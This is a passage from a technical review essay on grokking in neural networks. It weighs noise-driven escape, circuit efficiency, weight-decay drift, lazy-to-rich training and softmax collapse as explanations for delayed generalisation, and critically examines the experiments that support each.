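Multiply both sides by e^(C/T) and integrate from w₀ to a point beyond the peak, where there are hardly any copies yet. This gives

J × ∫ e^(C/T) dw = T p(w₀) e^(C(w₀)/T).

Inside the well, the copies are still distributed almost as they would be at equilibrium, so their number is p(w₀) e^(C(w₀)/T) × ∫ e^(−C/T) dw. Dividing this number by the flow gives the average escape time:

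τ = (1/T) × ∫_well e^(−C/T) dw × ∫_peak e^(C/T) dw.

Only the bottom of the well matters for the first integral and only the top of the peak for the second. If C has curvature k₀ at the bottom and −k₁ at the top, both are Gaussian integrals, and the result is

τ = 2π/√(k₀k₁) × e^(H/T), so ln τ = constant + H/T,

where H is the height of the peak above the bottom. This is the Arrhenius law. The logarithm of the escape time grows in proportion to 1/T, so small changes in noise have large effects. If H is five times the temperature, the exponential factor is about 150. Halving the temperature raises it to about 22,000.

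A passage can also be hard to get through because it is narrow. Kozyrev's account of grokking involves such an entropic barrier, with the network wandering at constant loss until it reaches a wider valley. If the passage is narrower than the well by a factor of e^E, the law becomes roughly ln τ = constant + H/T + E. In a plot of ln τ against 1/T, the height H sets the slope, while the narrowness E only shifts the whole line up. Measurements at several temperatures can therefore separate the two kinds of barrier.

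### Linear networks placed in a trap

In *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) tested the law by deliberately putting networks into a metastable state. Their networks had three layers and 170 weights but no non-linearity, so each network multiplied its input by a single matrix. The data contained two features to learn, with correlations of 0.9 and 0.8.

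The trap comes from weight decay. Suppose the network has learned the weaker feature to strength s. This strength is a product of three layers, so each layer contributes s^(1/3), and with weight decay of strength β the quantity that training lowers is

C(s) = ½(0.8 − s)² + (3β/2) s^(2/3).

When s is tiny, s^(2/3) is much larger than s, so the penalty grows faster than the error shrinks. The loss therefore has a well at s = 0, and a network that has lost the feature can't regain it by small downhill steps. With moderate weight decay, the loss also has a second well, where the network has learned part or most of the feature.

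Ersoy and Wiesner first trained networks with weight decay so strong that they lost the weaker feature, then lowered the weight decay to β = 0.32 and continued training with batches of 64 examples. The networks stayed trapped without the weaker feature for about 5,500 epochs, then learned it abruptly. Networks that had lost both features took more than 7,000 epochs to learn the stronger one and more than 10,000 in total to learn both. Networks that started from random weights learned both in about 10 epochs.

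They then measured escape times at five learning rates, with 50 runs at each. Since the effective temperature is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size, the logarithm of the escape time should rise linearly with the batch size divided by the learning rate. A straight line fit well (R² = 0.991), but its slope gave a barrier of 0.15 ± 0.05, about 50 times the 0.003 they had calculated for the easiest way out of the trap.

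They attribute the gap to the other 169 directions in weight space, in which the pass is less sharply curved than the well. This explanation has two problems. First, the pass's shape in those directions is an entropic effect, so it changes the height of the line but not its slope, and they estimated the barrier from the slope. Second, a pass wider than the well makes escape faster according to the formula they start from, but their next step changes a sign and turns the same effect into a higher barrier.

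The figure of 0.003 is doubtful too. At β = 0.32, the formula for C(s) has its peak at s ≈ 0.09, about 0.028 above the well at zero, which would shrink the gap from fiftyfold to about fivefold. The second well, where the network has learned the weaker feature, is at s ≈ 0.34 and is about 0.02 higher than the well at zero. According to the formula, it is the lower of the two only when β is below about 0.29. If so, the trapped networks moved from the more favourable state to the less favourable one, which is the reverse of escaping a metastable state. The formula can't be far off, because it predicts that the second well disappears at β ≈ 0.35, and in the experiment this happened at 0.36.

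Changing the learning rate changes the step size as well as the temperature. A network that takes steps a tenth as long needs ten times as many to cover the same distance, even with no barrier to cross. For the five learning rates in the experiment, escape times inversely proportional to the learning rate would still give an R² of 0.91. The higher measured value of 0.991 is some evidence for a barrier, but with only five points it is hard to tell the two explanations apart. Varying the batch size at a fixed learning rate would be a cleaner test.

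In another run, with only 25 training examples and a β of 0.0025, Ersoy and Wiesner produced a curve that looks more like ordinary grokking. Training error soon reached a plateau, while test error stayed higher for about 1,500 epochs and then fell sharply. But the stated batch size was again 64, so unless the batches contained repeats, every step used all 25 examples and there was no batch noise. At such a small β, the formula also gives a barrier of only about 0.00000001. The network may have just moved slowly off a nearly flat region.

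The experiments show that a network can stay in a poor solution for thousands of epochs and then leave it abruptly. They are weaker evidence that this happens in grokking. Networks that started from random weights never got stuck in the poor solution, whereas ordinary networks on modular arithmetic start from random weights and memorise anyway. Ersoy and Wiesner acknowledge that a linear network can't memorise these data, and they suggest that what people call grokking may include several different phenomena. In their model, weight decay creates the barrier and more of it makes the barrier higher, but on modular arithmetic weight decay generally helps networks to generalise. Power and colleagues' million-step run had no weight decay, so a barrier created by weight decay can't explain it.

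### Memorisation as a glass

Zhang and colleagues' comparison with glass doesn't require a barrier. When a liquid cools too fast to crystallise, its molecules slow down until they are practically stuck, even though no single barrier separates them from a better arrangement. In *Tunneling the Loss Landscape*, Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of such slowing in training itself.

They trained a one-layer transformer on x² + y modulo 67, with 70% of the pairs in the training set, and averaged the results over 20 runs. Each step used the whole training set, and there was no dropout (a common technique that randomly switches off neurons), so the training had no source of randomness after the first step. The networks generalised after about 3,000 epochs. Chan and colleagues followed three quantities:

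- the distance the weights moved in 20 epochs, which fell from about 1 to about 0.01 in the first 100 epochs and to about 0.0001 by epoch 10,000;
- the correlation between copies of one network that continued training separately, each with tiny random changes to its weights;
- the straightness of the path, which they express as a fractal dimension: 1 for a straight line and 2 for a random walk.

Copies of the network made at the start of training drifted apart, stayed about the same distance apart through the memorising phase, and drifted further apart around the time they generalised. Copies made at epoch 100 or 1,000 remained almost identical for a long time and separated only slightly near the end. Physicists use the term "ageing" for this dependence on waiting time (here, how long training ran before the copies were made), and it is typical of glasses. The fractal dimension of the training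 path fell to about 1 once the network had memorised, so the path was nearly straight.

The slow movement and the ageing fit the comparison with glass, but the straight path fits less well, because molecules in a glass jiggle constantly without travelling far. The ageing may also have a simpler cause. If the weights hardly move after epoch 100, copies made after that have little opportunity to separate, whatever the landscape looks like.

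Chan and colleagues also adapted a technique from simulations of glass, in which swapping particles of different sizes helps a material settle. Whenever the path in a layer became nearly straight, they picked about 2% of the layer's weights at random, swapped their values in pairs, and undid the swaps if they raised the loss above its value at the start of training. With these swaps, networks generalised after about 650 epochs, compared with about 3,000 for AdamW with weight decay. Adding strong Gaussian noise to the weights had a similar effect. Neither method used weight decay, and both were faster than the same optimiser without swaps or noise.

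The result shows that randomly scrambling a network's weights can shorten the delay. Both the glass picture and the metastable picture predict this, so the result doesn't show which kind of obstacle the network was facing. A swap also damages what the network has memorised, which raises the loss and brings back the large gradients that had disappeared. The network may generalise sooner because these gradients start it moving again, rather than because the swap carried it past an obstacle.

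### Grokking without noise

Noise-driven escape can't be a general explanation of the delay, although it may still contribute in runs that use small batches. The Arrhenius law gives an infinite escape time at zero temperature, so a network in a well with no noise should stay there forever. Yet Chan and colleagues' networks left the memorising solution under full-batch training, as Nanda and colleagues' main network had done. When Chan and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to the weights to measure the correlations, it made no visible difference to training performance.

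With a large learning rate, gradient descent can make the weights overshoot and bounce around in a way that is hard to distinguish from noise. Tiny differences grow quickly in a process that sensitive, so two nearly identical copies soon end up far apart. The copies made during the memorising phase stayed close together, which is evidence against this kind of disorder in these runs.

Another reply is that the well might disappear as training continues, so that the network can leave without climbing out. Weight decay keeps changing the weights after the network has memorised, and could slowly carry it to a point from which it can move downhill. That is a reasonable account of full-batch grokking, but it means that this drift sets the length of the delay and the temperature has no effect on it. The account also differs from Rubin and colleagues' model of modular addition, in which the well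 at zero never disappears.

Even in ordinary SGD, noise becomes a less plausible cause of grokking as the fit improves. Ersoy and Wiesner point to earlier work showing that for squared error, where the noise weakens along with the loss, the barrier to escape depends on the difference in the logarithm of the loss. If a network's training loss falls a thousandfold after it has memorised the data, escape therefore becomes harder, because the same loss peak is now further above it on a logarithmic scale.

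### How widely should the switching times scatter?

Timing offers another test. The single random jump of the two-state model gives widely scattered switching times, a long series of small moves gives less scatter, and a steady drift gives hardly any. For a sequence of equally slow random events, the spread is as follows:

| Random events needed | Standard deviation, as a share of the mean | Time by which 90% of runs have switched, divided by the time for 10% |
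|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 22 |
| 10 | 32% | 2.3 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.3 |

Runs with different initial weights aren't ideal for this test because they may start at different distances from the generalising solution, which would scatter their generalisation times even if each network followed a fixed course. It would be better to copy one memorising network many times, continue training each copy with fresh noise, and record when each one generalises. Chan and colleagues did something close to this, and their copies were still almost identical long after they separated, which suggests a shared course rather than independent escapes. But the noise was far too weak to affect the timing, so the experiment provides little evidence about SGD with small batches.

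Ersoy and Wiesner ran 50 networks at each learning rate and mention that escape times varied, but they report only the averages, which don't settle whether memorisation is a metastable state that noise escapes. The spread would be a useful check on their account, since escape over a single barrier should give a standard deviation about as large as the mean. *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent* (Žunkovič and Ilievski, 2024) derives the exact distribution of grokking times for two simple models of rule learning. This shows that a theory of grokking can predict the whole distribution, which is much harder to match by accident than an average.

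A narrow spread of switching times wouldn't rule out every kind of random escape. In Rubin and colleagues' theory, neurons cross their barriers one by one. If a network has 1,024 neurons that cross independently, and it generalises once half of them have crossed, its switching time varies by only about 5%, even though each neuron's crossing time is as random as in the first row of the table. Detecting this kind of random escape would require recording when individual neurons change.

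The same idea could reconcile Rubin and colleagues' barrier with Zhang and colleagues' map. If neurons cross their barriers separately, there are many possible combinations of neurons that have and haven't crossed, so networks with intermediate accuracy could fill plenty of volume. The map would then show no dip, even though each neuron faces its own barrier.

Larger networks should make the difference clearer. At a first-order transition, the barrier between the two wells grows with the system, while a continuous transition has no barrier. When Rubin and colleagues increased the width, the input dimension and the amount of data together, the transition became sharper and the measured distribution of overlaps came closer to the predicted one. This supports their equilibrium theory in the cubic model. The theory also implies something stronger about the delay in modular addition. The barrier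 there is proportional to the modulus P, so if the other settings are scaled as the theory requires, the logarithm of the escape time should also grow in proportion to P. Doubling P would then roughly square the exponential factor in the delay. If the network instead drifted steadily out of memorisation, there would be no reason to expect such steep growth.

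## Does weight decay explain the delay, and would that make it Bayesian?

Weight decay is the most obvious source of a steady drift out of memorisation, and it also corresponds to a Gaussian prior. Even if it sets the length of the delay, that wouldn't be enough to show that training samples from the posterior, because a prior can affect training without such sampling. Grokking might therefore look like evidence for the Bayesian account even in runs without noise.

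### Two circuits that fit the same data

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that a grokking network contains two competing circuits. Both give the right answers on the training data, but the generalising circuit is more "efficient", meaning that it produces the same logits with a smaller weight norm. Logits are the scores a network gives to each possible answer, and its output is the answer with the highest score. Raising the correct logits lowers the cross-entropy even after the network has fitted every example, but it takes larger weights, which weight decay penalises. Training can therefore lower the penalised loss by strengthening the more efficient circuit and weakening the other, while training accuracy stays at 100%.

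How the strength divides depends on how fast the cost grows. In a simple network with κ layers, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the logits by c^κ. A circuit that needs a norm of P for a logit of 1 then needs a norm of P × g^(1/κ) for a logit of g. In a simulation, Varma and colleagues set P to 1 for the generalising circuit and 2 for the memorising one. If the squared norms add up, the cheapest way to split a fixed total logit into a generalising part g and a memorising part m is

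g/m = 4^(κ/(2 − κ)).

They used κ = 1.2, which makes the generalising part eight times as large as the memorising part. When κ is 2 or more, the weight decay penalty is lowest if the network uses only the generalising circuit.

The simulated circuits were fixed tables of answers, and training adjusted only their strengths. The usual grokking curves appeared when the generalising circuit was more efficient and slower to grow than the memorising one. When the researchers made the generalising circuit less efficient, the test loss never fell, and when both circuits grew equally fast, there was no delay. Efficiency therefore explains which circuit the network ends up using. The delay comes from the slow growth of the generalising circuit, which Varma and colleagues assume in their theory and list as an open puzzle.

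### A critical amount of data

Suppose someone adds one example to the training set. A generalising circuit already gets it right, so it needs no more weight norm than before. A memorising circuit almost certainly gets it wrong and needs extra weight norm to store it. The norm needed to memorise therefore grows with the amount of data while the norm needed to generalise stays the same, and the two are equal at some critical dataset size. Below that size, memorising needs less norm than generalising, however long training lasts.

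Varma and colleagues tested this on one-layer transformers learning addition modulo 113, using the whole training set at every step. They trained some networks on random answers so that they would only memorise. They trained others on large training sets so that they would only generalise, and checked that over 95% of the size of the logits came from the circular algorithm. The weight norm needed to produce a given logit rose with the amount of data in the memorising networks and stayed flat in the generalising ones. This norm varied a lot between random starts, and the most efficient memorising networks needed a smaller one than the generalising networks did.

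The theory also predicts that grokking can be reversed. The researchers trained networks on all 12,769 pairs until they generalised perfectly, then continued training them on a small subset of the same pairs. Training accuracy stayed at 100%, but with small enough subsets, accuracy on the other pairs fell to nearly zero, which the researchers call ungrokking. The fall was sharp, and the subset size at which it happened didn't depend on the strength of weight decay. They had predicted this too, because changing that strength doesn't change which circuit needs the smaller weights.

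Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally strong, which could produce partial generalisation. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, and at least six clearly ended at an intermediate accuracy. Many others paused there for millions of epochs. One network trained on 1,532 pairs reached about 55% accuracy after 8 million epochs, stayed there for another 10 million, and then generalised fully as its weight norm suddenly dropped.

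These successes are qualitative. In the online discussion of *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, one of the researchers said that the team had tried and failed to make quantitative predictions. They had expected logits and weight norm to follow a power law, as in the simulation, but nearly all their evidence seemed to contradict this. The researcher acknowledged that networks trained on random answers may differ from the memorising circuits in real grokking runs.

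The critical size also depends on the starting weights. One network that started from random weights reached about 70% accuracy with roughly 2,000 pairs, while networks that had already grokked settled at the same accuracy with 800 to 1,000. The starting point wouldn't matter if training had reached a sampler's equilibrium or the minimum of the penalised loss. The networks that had already grokked also ended with lower training loss than networks trained from random weights on the same amount of data, so training from random weights had either got stuck or not finished.

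### Drift along the weights that fit

Earlier, in *Omnigrok* (2023), Liu, Michaud and Tegmark attributed the delay to the norm of the whole network. They produced grokking on images and text by starting networks with very large weights. These networks memorise quickly, but weight decay takes much longer to bring the norm down to the range in which they generalise.

Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, turned this idea into a theorem. They study gradient descent with infinitely small steps, in which the weights w follow

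dw/dt = −∇F(w) − λw,

where F is the training loss and λ is the strength of weight decay, not the local learning coefficient. When λ is very small, the motion has two stages. At first the weights move almost as they would without weight decay, until they reach a set M of weights that fit the data. Then, over times of order 1/λ, they drift along M. Any part of the shrinkage that points away from M raises the loss, and the gradient immediately cancels it. What remains is

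dw/dt = −λ P(w) w,

where P(w) keeps only the component that points along M. The norm falls until no small movement along M can reduce it further. With a learning rate of η, a time of 1/λ takes 1/(ηλ) steps.

A model with two weights shows both stages. Its single training example requires w₁ + w₂ = 2, its loss is ½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)², and its weights start at (5, 1). With λ = 0.001, the sum comes within about 0.01 of 2 after 3 units of time, when the weights are close to (3, −1). The difference between the weights doesn't affect the training loss, so only weight decay shrinks it, as 4e^(−λt). If the true weights are (1, 1), the error in w₁ is half this difference. It falls below 0.1 after ln 20/λ, or about 3,000 units, so the model takes about a thousand times as long to generalise as to fit its data.

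If the true weights had been (3, −1), the same drift would have ruined a nearly perfect model. The theorem guarantees only a smaller norm, and whether that helps depends on the task. *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation* (Kur, Rugina and colleagues, 2026) proves that the choice of norm can also matter a great deal. For linear regression with far more features than examples, it constructs a family of norms that differ in one setting. On one side of a threshold in that setting, the smallest weights that fit the data match the true weights exactly, while on the other side they still fit the data but predict no better than a model with every weight at zero.

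Weight decay shrinks the sum of the squared weights, but the network's structure can turn this into a different preference among functions. Boursier and colleagues tried to recover a 20 × 20 table of rank 3 by fitting a product of two matrices to half of its entries. Weight decay keeps the two matrices small, which favours a product of low rank. The training loss fell quickly, while the product still had many large components. Much later, all but three of these components shrank away, and the model recovered the table.

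The theorem doesn't cover the standard grokking runs. It assumes that the weights would stay bounded without weight decay, which rules out cross-entropy on data the network can fit perfectly. It also excludes ReLU networks, although Boursier and colleagues observed the same two stages in a small ReLU network.

### Predicted and measured delays

If weight decay sets the pace, multiplying either the learning rate or the weight decay by ten should cut the delay to about a tenth. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, propose a more detailed formula:

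delay ∝ (1/ηλ) × ln(V_mem/V_post),

where V_mem is the squared weight norm when the network has memorised and V_post the squared norm after it has generalised. The reasoning is that each step multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, so the norm decays exponentially from one value to the other.

The same reasoning gives the constant of proportionality. If nothing opposes the shrinkage, each step multiplies the squared norm by about 1 − 2ηλ, so the delay should be ln(V_mem/V_post)/(2ηλ). Truong and colleagues trained transformers on addition modulo 97, with ten runs at each strength of weight decay. The table compares the predicted delays with those implied by their averages.

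| Weight decay | Total steps to generalise | Delay after memorising | Delay predicted from free shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12,700 | 12,100 | 9,700 |
| 0.3 | 4,900 | 4,200 | 3,950 |
| 0.5 | 3,150 | 2,150 | 2,400 |
| 1.0 | 2,100 | 990 | 1,140 |

The prediction is within about 20% in every row, without any fitted constant. Between the first row and the last, the delay falls twelvefold but the total time falls only sixfold, because the total includes the time to memorise, which weight decay doesn't shorten.

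This test is weaker than it looks, because V_post is measured in the same runs after they have generalised. If a norm shrinks at a constant proportional rate, the logarithm of its ratio between any two moments is proportional to the time between them, whatever causes the network to generalise. A forecast has to estimate V_post in advance. Truong and colleagues also built a method that forecasts the delay when the network memorises the training data, with an average error of 35% over 60 runs.

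The formula's simple inverse law fails for learning rates between 0.002 and 0.0001. Cutting the rate by a factor of 20 across this range lengthened the time to generalise by a factor of 119, from 840 to about 100,000 steps. Truong and colleagues suggest that at very low learning rates the norms change too, and that the network takes longer to generalise even after its norm has fallen.

Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, found the opposite deviation. He trained networks with two hidden layers in 384 configurations, on addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97, and fitted a power law to the 297 runs that generalised:

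steps to generalise ∝ width^(−0.27) × data^(−2.04) × η^(−0.50) × λ^(−0.64).

By this law, ten times as much weight decay makes generalisation only 4.4 times faster, and a tenfold learning rate makes it 3.2 times faster. Kataria's method explains part of the gap between the two studies. Kataria fitted the total number of steps rather than the delay. For the totals in the second column of the table, the exponent for weight decay would be about −0.8, compared with about −1.1 for the delay. The main fit also leaves out 59 runs that hadn't generalised after 150,000 steps. Many of these had weak weight decay, so leaving them out makes the effect of weight decay look smaller. These biases could account for much of the difference between the studies' results for weight decay, but their results for the learning rate remain far apart.

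In Kataria's experiments, the amount of training data had the strongest effect. Doubling the training fraction cut the time to about a quarter, which the theorem of Boursier and colleagues doesn't predict. Circuit efficiency may explain it. A network may start with a larger norm than it needs to memorise its data, and the memorising circuit may begin to fail only when weight decay has removed the excess. More data raises the norm that memorising requires, so the network reaches this point sooner. This would also fit Kataria's finding that, in the 14 runs where he could compare them, the speed at which the norm fell predicted when a network would generalise, but the norm at memorisation didn't.

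Truong and colleagues also varied the modulus. As it rose from 53 to 127, the average delay fell from about 2,100 steps to about 600. In the theory of Rubin and colleagues, a barrier grows with the modulus, which would suggest that the delay should get longer. But the experiment didn't follow the scaling that their theory requires, because the network stayed the same size and was always trained on half of the table, so the number of examples grew with the modulus.

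In some networks weight decay hardly affects the timing. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, trained a network with one hidden layer and squared-error loss on addition modulo 97. It took about 12,700 steps to generalise with no weight decay and 13,400 with a weight decay of 0.1. The network still got the last few training examples wrong when its accuracy on unseen pairs began to rise, so the training loss could still have been driving the change.

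### Does falling complexity cause the switch?

Small weights are only one way for a network to be simple. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) measured a network's complexity by its compressed file size. They rounded the weights and replaced weight matrices with low-rank approximations, as coarsely as they could without changing the training loss by more than a set amount, then compressed the result with a standard program. On four modular arithmetic tasks, complexity rose while the networks memorised and fell as they generalised. Networks without regularisation stayed complex and never generalised. DeMoss and colleagues conclude that a transition in complexity is the "central mechanism" of grokking.

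Timing alone can't establish that becoming simpler makes a network generalise, because generalising could equally make it simpler. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) also reports that validation loss drops just as the weight matrices become low-rank, and that no low-rank solution seems to develop without weight decay. DeMoss and colleagues added a penalty on complexity and got simpler networks that grokked, but they always combined it with weight decay, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of complexity.

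Mehendale and Chopra examined the order of events more closely by tracking the effective rank of weight matrices, which is roughly the number of directions in which a matrix acts strongly. All 29 transformers that grokked memorised the training pairs within 250 steps but took between 6,500 and 21,000 steps to reach 95% accuracy on unseen pairs. The effective rank of one central matrix fell most steeply about 900 steps after a network reached 95%, whether it got there early or late. The drop began earlier, but by then accuracy on unseen pairs had already passed 10% in 28 of the 29 networks. Networks that memorised and never generalised lost 15 to 23% of their effective rank over the same period, compared with about 60% in those that grokked.

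They also forced matrices to have low rank from the start by writing each as a product of two smaller ones. This itself changes the speed of training, so they compared each run with one using a similar product that could still reach full rank. The finished solution needs about 13 directions of the central matrix. Capping that matrix's rank at 32 left the average time to generalise about the same, at 14,350 steps against 14,100. Caps of 24 and 16 made generalisation slower and less reliable. Capping the rank of the matrix that encodes the input numbers hurt generalisation more, and only 5 of 20 such networks generalised. In the network with one hidden layer, a penalty that lowered the rank before generalisation delayed generalisation from 12,700 to 16,200 steps.

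This is good evidence that losing rank isn't what makes a network generalise, but it doesn't refute the idea that networks move towards simpler solutions. A cap on rank may remove directions that training uses to find the generalising circuit, even if the finished circuit doesn't need them. Rank also isn't the same as weight norm, which Mehendale and Chopra didn't control. In Varma and colleagues' theory, the generalising circuit has to grow before the memorising one becomes unnecessary, so most of the simplification should come late. Mehendale and Chopra found this order when they tracked the two circuits separately. The generalising one formed about 1,000 steps before the network had discarded most of the memorised answers. This timing does count against DeMoss and colleagues' claim if they mean that falling complexity triggers the switch from memorising to generalising.

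### A prior without the volume

Weight decay directly limits only part of the information in the weights, as DeMoss and colleagues count it. If a weight can lie anywhere in a range of width r, and the loss tolerates an error of δ in it, specifying the weight takes ln(r/δ) nats. Summed over all the weights, this is −ln V, the volume term in the free energy. Weight decay narrows r, but DeMoss and colleagues point out that the network can still store information in fine differences between weights. The penalty doesn't reward a solution for tolerating a larger δ.

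Langevin dynamics does respond to that tolerance. Imagine a straight valley of weights that fit the data, with x the position along it and kᵢ(x) the curvatures across it. Noise spreads the weights over a width proportional to √(T/kᵢ) in each direction across the valley. The free energy at x is therefore

F(x) = λx²/2T + ½ Σ ln kᵢ(x) + constant,

and the average drift along the valley is

−T dF/dx = −λx − (T/2) Σ d(ln kᵢ)/dx.

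The first term is the drift that Boursier and colleagues describe, and the second is the drift towards wider parts of the valley in Larsson's example. A sampler needs both. Without noise, T is zero and the second term vanishes, so training moves the network towards the most probable weights nearby, regardless of the volume around them. The main experiments of Nanda, Varma, Kataria, and Mehendale and Chopra had no such noise, because they all computed every step from the whole training set.

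Sampling and noiseless descent can reach different solutions. Suppose, at T = 1, that the generalising solution's smaller weights give it an advantage of 10 nats, but that it needs ten more directions set precisely, each with a curvature 100 times that of the penalty. Each of these directions reduces the solution's log probability by 2.3 nats, or 23 in total. A sampler would then be e^13 times as likely to return the memorising solution. Noiseless descent that could reach both would still end at the generalising one.

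Measurements of real grokking runs differ on whether the volume term helps or hinders the transition. The runs of Fan and colleagues ended in sharper regions, so weight decay or something else had to overcome the volume term. In the runs of Cullen and colleagues, it may have helped, because the curvature fell during the transition.

The finished weights look more like the result of optimisation than like a posterior sample. In a posterior sample, weights that don't affect the training loss keep the full spread of the prior, whereas weight decay without noise shrinks them towards zero. With the settings Mehendale and Chopra used, it reduces such weights to 2% of their starting size within 4,000 steps, and after generalisation 8 to 13 directions in each main matrix were enough to reproduce the outputs to within 10%. Similarly, Zhang, Chan and colleagues found that an attention matrix used far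 fewer directions after ordinary training than in a network drawn by sampling.

Even describing weight decay as a Gaussian prior is inexact for most of these runs, because they used AdamW. AdamW rescales the loss gradient separately for each weight but doesn't rescale the shrinkage from weight decay. It therefore converges where the shrinkage balances the rescaled gradient, which generally isn't the peak of any posterior with the same Gaussian prior on every weight.

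However, the Bayesian sampling hypothesis is about functions, and an optimum and a sample can compute the same function with different weights. Ungrokking is compatible with both accounts, because removing examples also lets many more wrong tables back into the posterior. The critical dataset size may even be similar under both. Panickssery and Vaintrob's learning coefficients imply a threshold of 8p examples, which is 904 for p = 113. The networks that Varma and colleagues retrained on smaller sets fell to 70% accuracy at about that size. The match could be luck, since it combines different architectures and a long extrapolation. If it is real, the solution with smaller weights in modular addition is also the one with more volume, at about the same amount of data. But small weights aren't necessary for generalising, since WanD's networks generalised as their weights grew. Where the solution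 with smaller weights doesn't have more volume, training with weight decay and no noise would favour the smaller weights and stop agreeing with the posterior.

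## Can optimisation dynamics alone produce the delay, and does the route leave a mark?

Some networks grok without noise or weight decay. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023), Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons on addition modulo 23, using plain gradient descent and squared error. The network fitted its training set, which contained 90% of the pairs, early and generalised later. Plain gradient descent adds no noise, and the norm of the weights grew during training, so neither random movement nor a drift towards smaller weights can explain the delay. The paper attributes it to the time gradient descent takes to change a network's features.

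### Fitting with the initial features

Near its initial weights w₀, a network is almost a linear function of the changes in its weights:

f(w) ≈ f(w₀) + ∇f(w₀)·(w − w₀).

In lazy training, the gradients at the initial weights, ∇f(w₀), act as a fixed set of features, and training only determines how to combine them. If these features suit the task poorly, the network can fit the training data and still fail on new data. In rich training, the weights move far enough to change the features themselves. Kumar and colleagues propose that a grokking network is lazy while it fits its training data and learns better features afterwards.

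They worked this out for a task in which the right answer is the square of the input's position along one direction in a D-dimensional space. A lazy network needs a number of examples proportional to D², while one that learns the direction needs roughly D. With an amount of data in between, a network can fail at first and generalise later. In one run, the test error rose early because the network fitted a linear function to the data, then fell after 1,000 to 2,000 epochs as the hidden weights lined up with the useful direction. This can happen only if the lazy solution leaves some training loss, because gradient descent without weight decay stops at zero loss.

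The length of the delay depends on a number α that multiplies the network's output. When α is large, changing the weights slightly changes the output a lot. Kumar and colleagues divide the learning rate by α², so each early step moves the weights by an amount proportional to 1/α and the output by an amount that doesn't depend on α. The network therefore fits its data about equally fast at every α, but its features change more slowly when α is large. Raising α lengthened the delay, and lowering it removed the delay on handwritten digits and in a one-layer transformer like that of Nanda and colleagues.

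Larger initial weights have the same effect. In a two-layer network, multiplying all the weights by σ multiplies the output by σ², and Kumar and colleagues found that the product σ²α determined how lazy the training was. This explains why Liu, Michaud and Tegmark could produce grokking by starting with very large weights. *Position: Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) treats grokking as the result of a poor initialisation and lists other remedies, such as enlarging the target values. It adds that, on other types of data, researchers have produced grokking only with greatly enlarged initial weights. Grokking on images may therefore reveal little about how image classifiers ordinarily train.

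Multiplying all of a classifier's outputs by α doesn't change which answer scores highest, so P_B(f|S) is the same at every α, even though the delay ranges from none to very long. A Langevin posterior based on cross-entropy does change with α, because α affects the network's confidence. But the lazy training explanation uses neither posterior. It depends only on how fast the output changes relative to the features.

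### Different preferences early and late in training

Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) prove in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* when the lazy phase ends for networks with large initial weights. Their theorem requires a small amount of weight decay, so it doesn't explain the delay without a weight penalty. It covers smooth networks in which multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c^L, where L is typically the number of layers.

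Let the initial weights be s times a fixed vector w₀, with s large, and let λ be the strength of the weight decay. Early in training, the weights shrink but barely change direction:

w(t) ≈ s e^(−λt) w₀.

The network's output contains the factor (s e^(−λt))^L. While this factor is large, a tiny change in the direction of the weights is enough to fit the data, so the network remains lazy. The factor stops being large when s e^(−λt) is about 1, which gives

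t ≈ (ln s)/λ.

For s = 100 and λ = 0.001, this is about 4,600 units of time. Squaring s doubles the time, as does halving λ. Slightly before this point, the network computes the best classifier available with its initial features. Slightly after it, the weights approach a solution that satisfies the first-order conditions for the largest margin, which is the largest lead the correct answers can have for weights of a given size. The transition is sharp because the two times differ by an arbitrarily small fraction when s is large enough.

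In one example, each input contained 100,000 numbers, all +1 or −1, and only three of them determined the answer. The early solution needs on the order of 3 × 100,000 examples to generalise. The late one, which favours using few of the numbers, needs on the order of 3² × ln 100,000, or about 100, though both estimates leave out constants. Lyu and colleagues used 256 examples, and the network grokked.

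They then reversed the effect by training on 32 examples from a task that suited the early solution. The network reached 100% accuracy on new data, but accuracy later fell to nearly 50%, which they call misgrokking. The late solution again had a large margin for its weight norm, but this time it generalised worse. Late training therefore doesn't favour generalisation as such, and whether a network groks or misgroks depends on how well the solutions favoured early and late in training suit the task.

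Lyu and colleagues also trained a network on addition modulo 97 without weight decay. It eventually generalised, but gradually, between about 10^100 and 10^10,000 units of training time, which they could reach only by raising the learning rate as the loss fell. With cross-entropy and a constant learning rate, the preference for a larger margin would be far too slow to produce grokking in practice. Kumar and colleagues' network generalised without weight decay in a reasonable time, but it was trained with squared error.

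### Rounding errors that stop learning

Rounding error can also stop learning altogether when training with cross-entropy. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by their sum. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number smaller than about 2^−23 to 1 gives exactly 1. Once the correct logit leads the others by about 16, their exponentials are therefore too small to change the sum. The computed loss is then exactly zero, and so is the gradient for the correct answer.

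Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, call this softmax collapse. (*Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* (2026) distinguishes it from a related failure caused by underflow, where a number is too small for the computer to store.) They trained networks on addition modulo 113 without regularisation, using the whole training set at every step. Some networks began to generalise and then stopped when rounding removed the gradients for many examples. The collapse came later in 64-bit arithmetic, where the correct logit can lead by about 36 before rounding removes the gradient. With less training data, the networks fitted their data more easily and collapsed sooner, sometimes before any generalisation.

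Rounding may explain why Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without regularisation, while Power and colleagues' division run did. Nanda and colleagues' main networks trained on 30% of the table, compared with 50% for the division run, so rounding could have stopped their training earlier.

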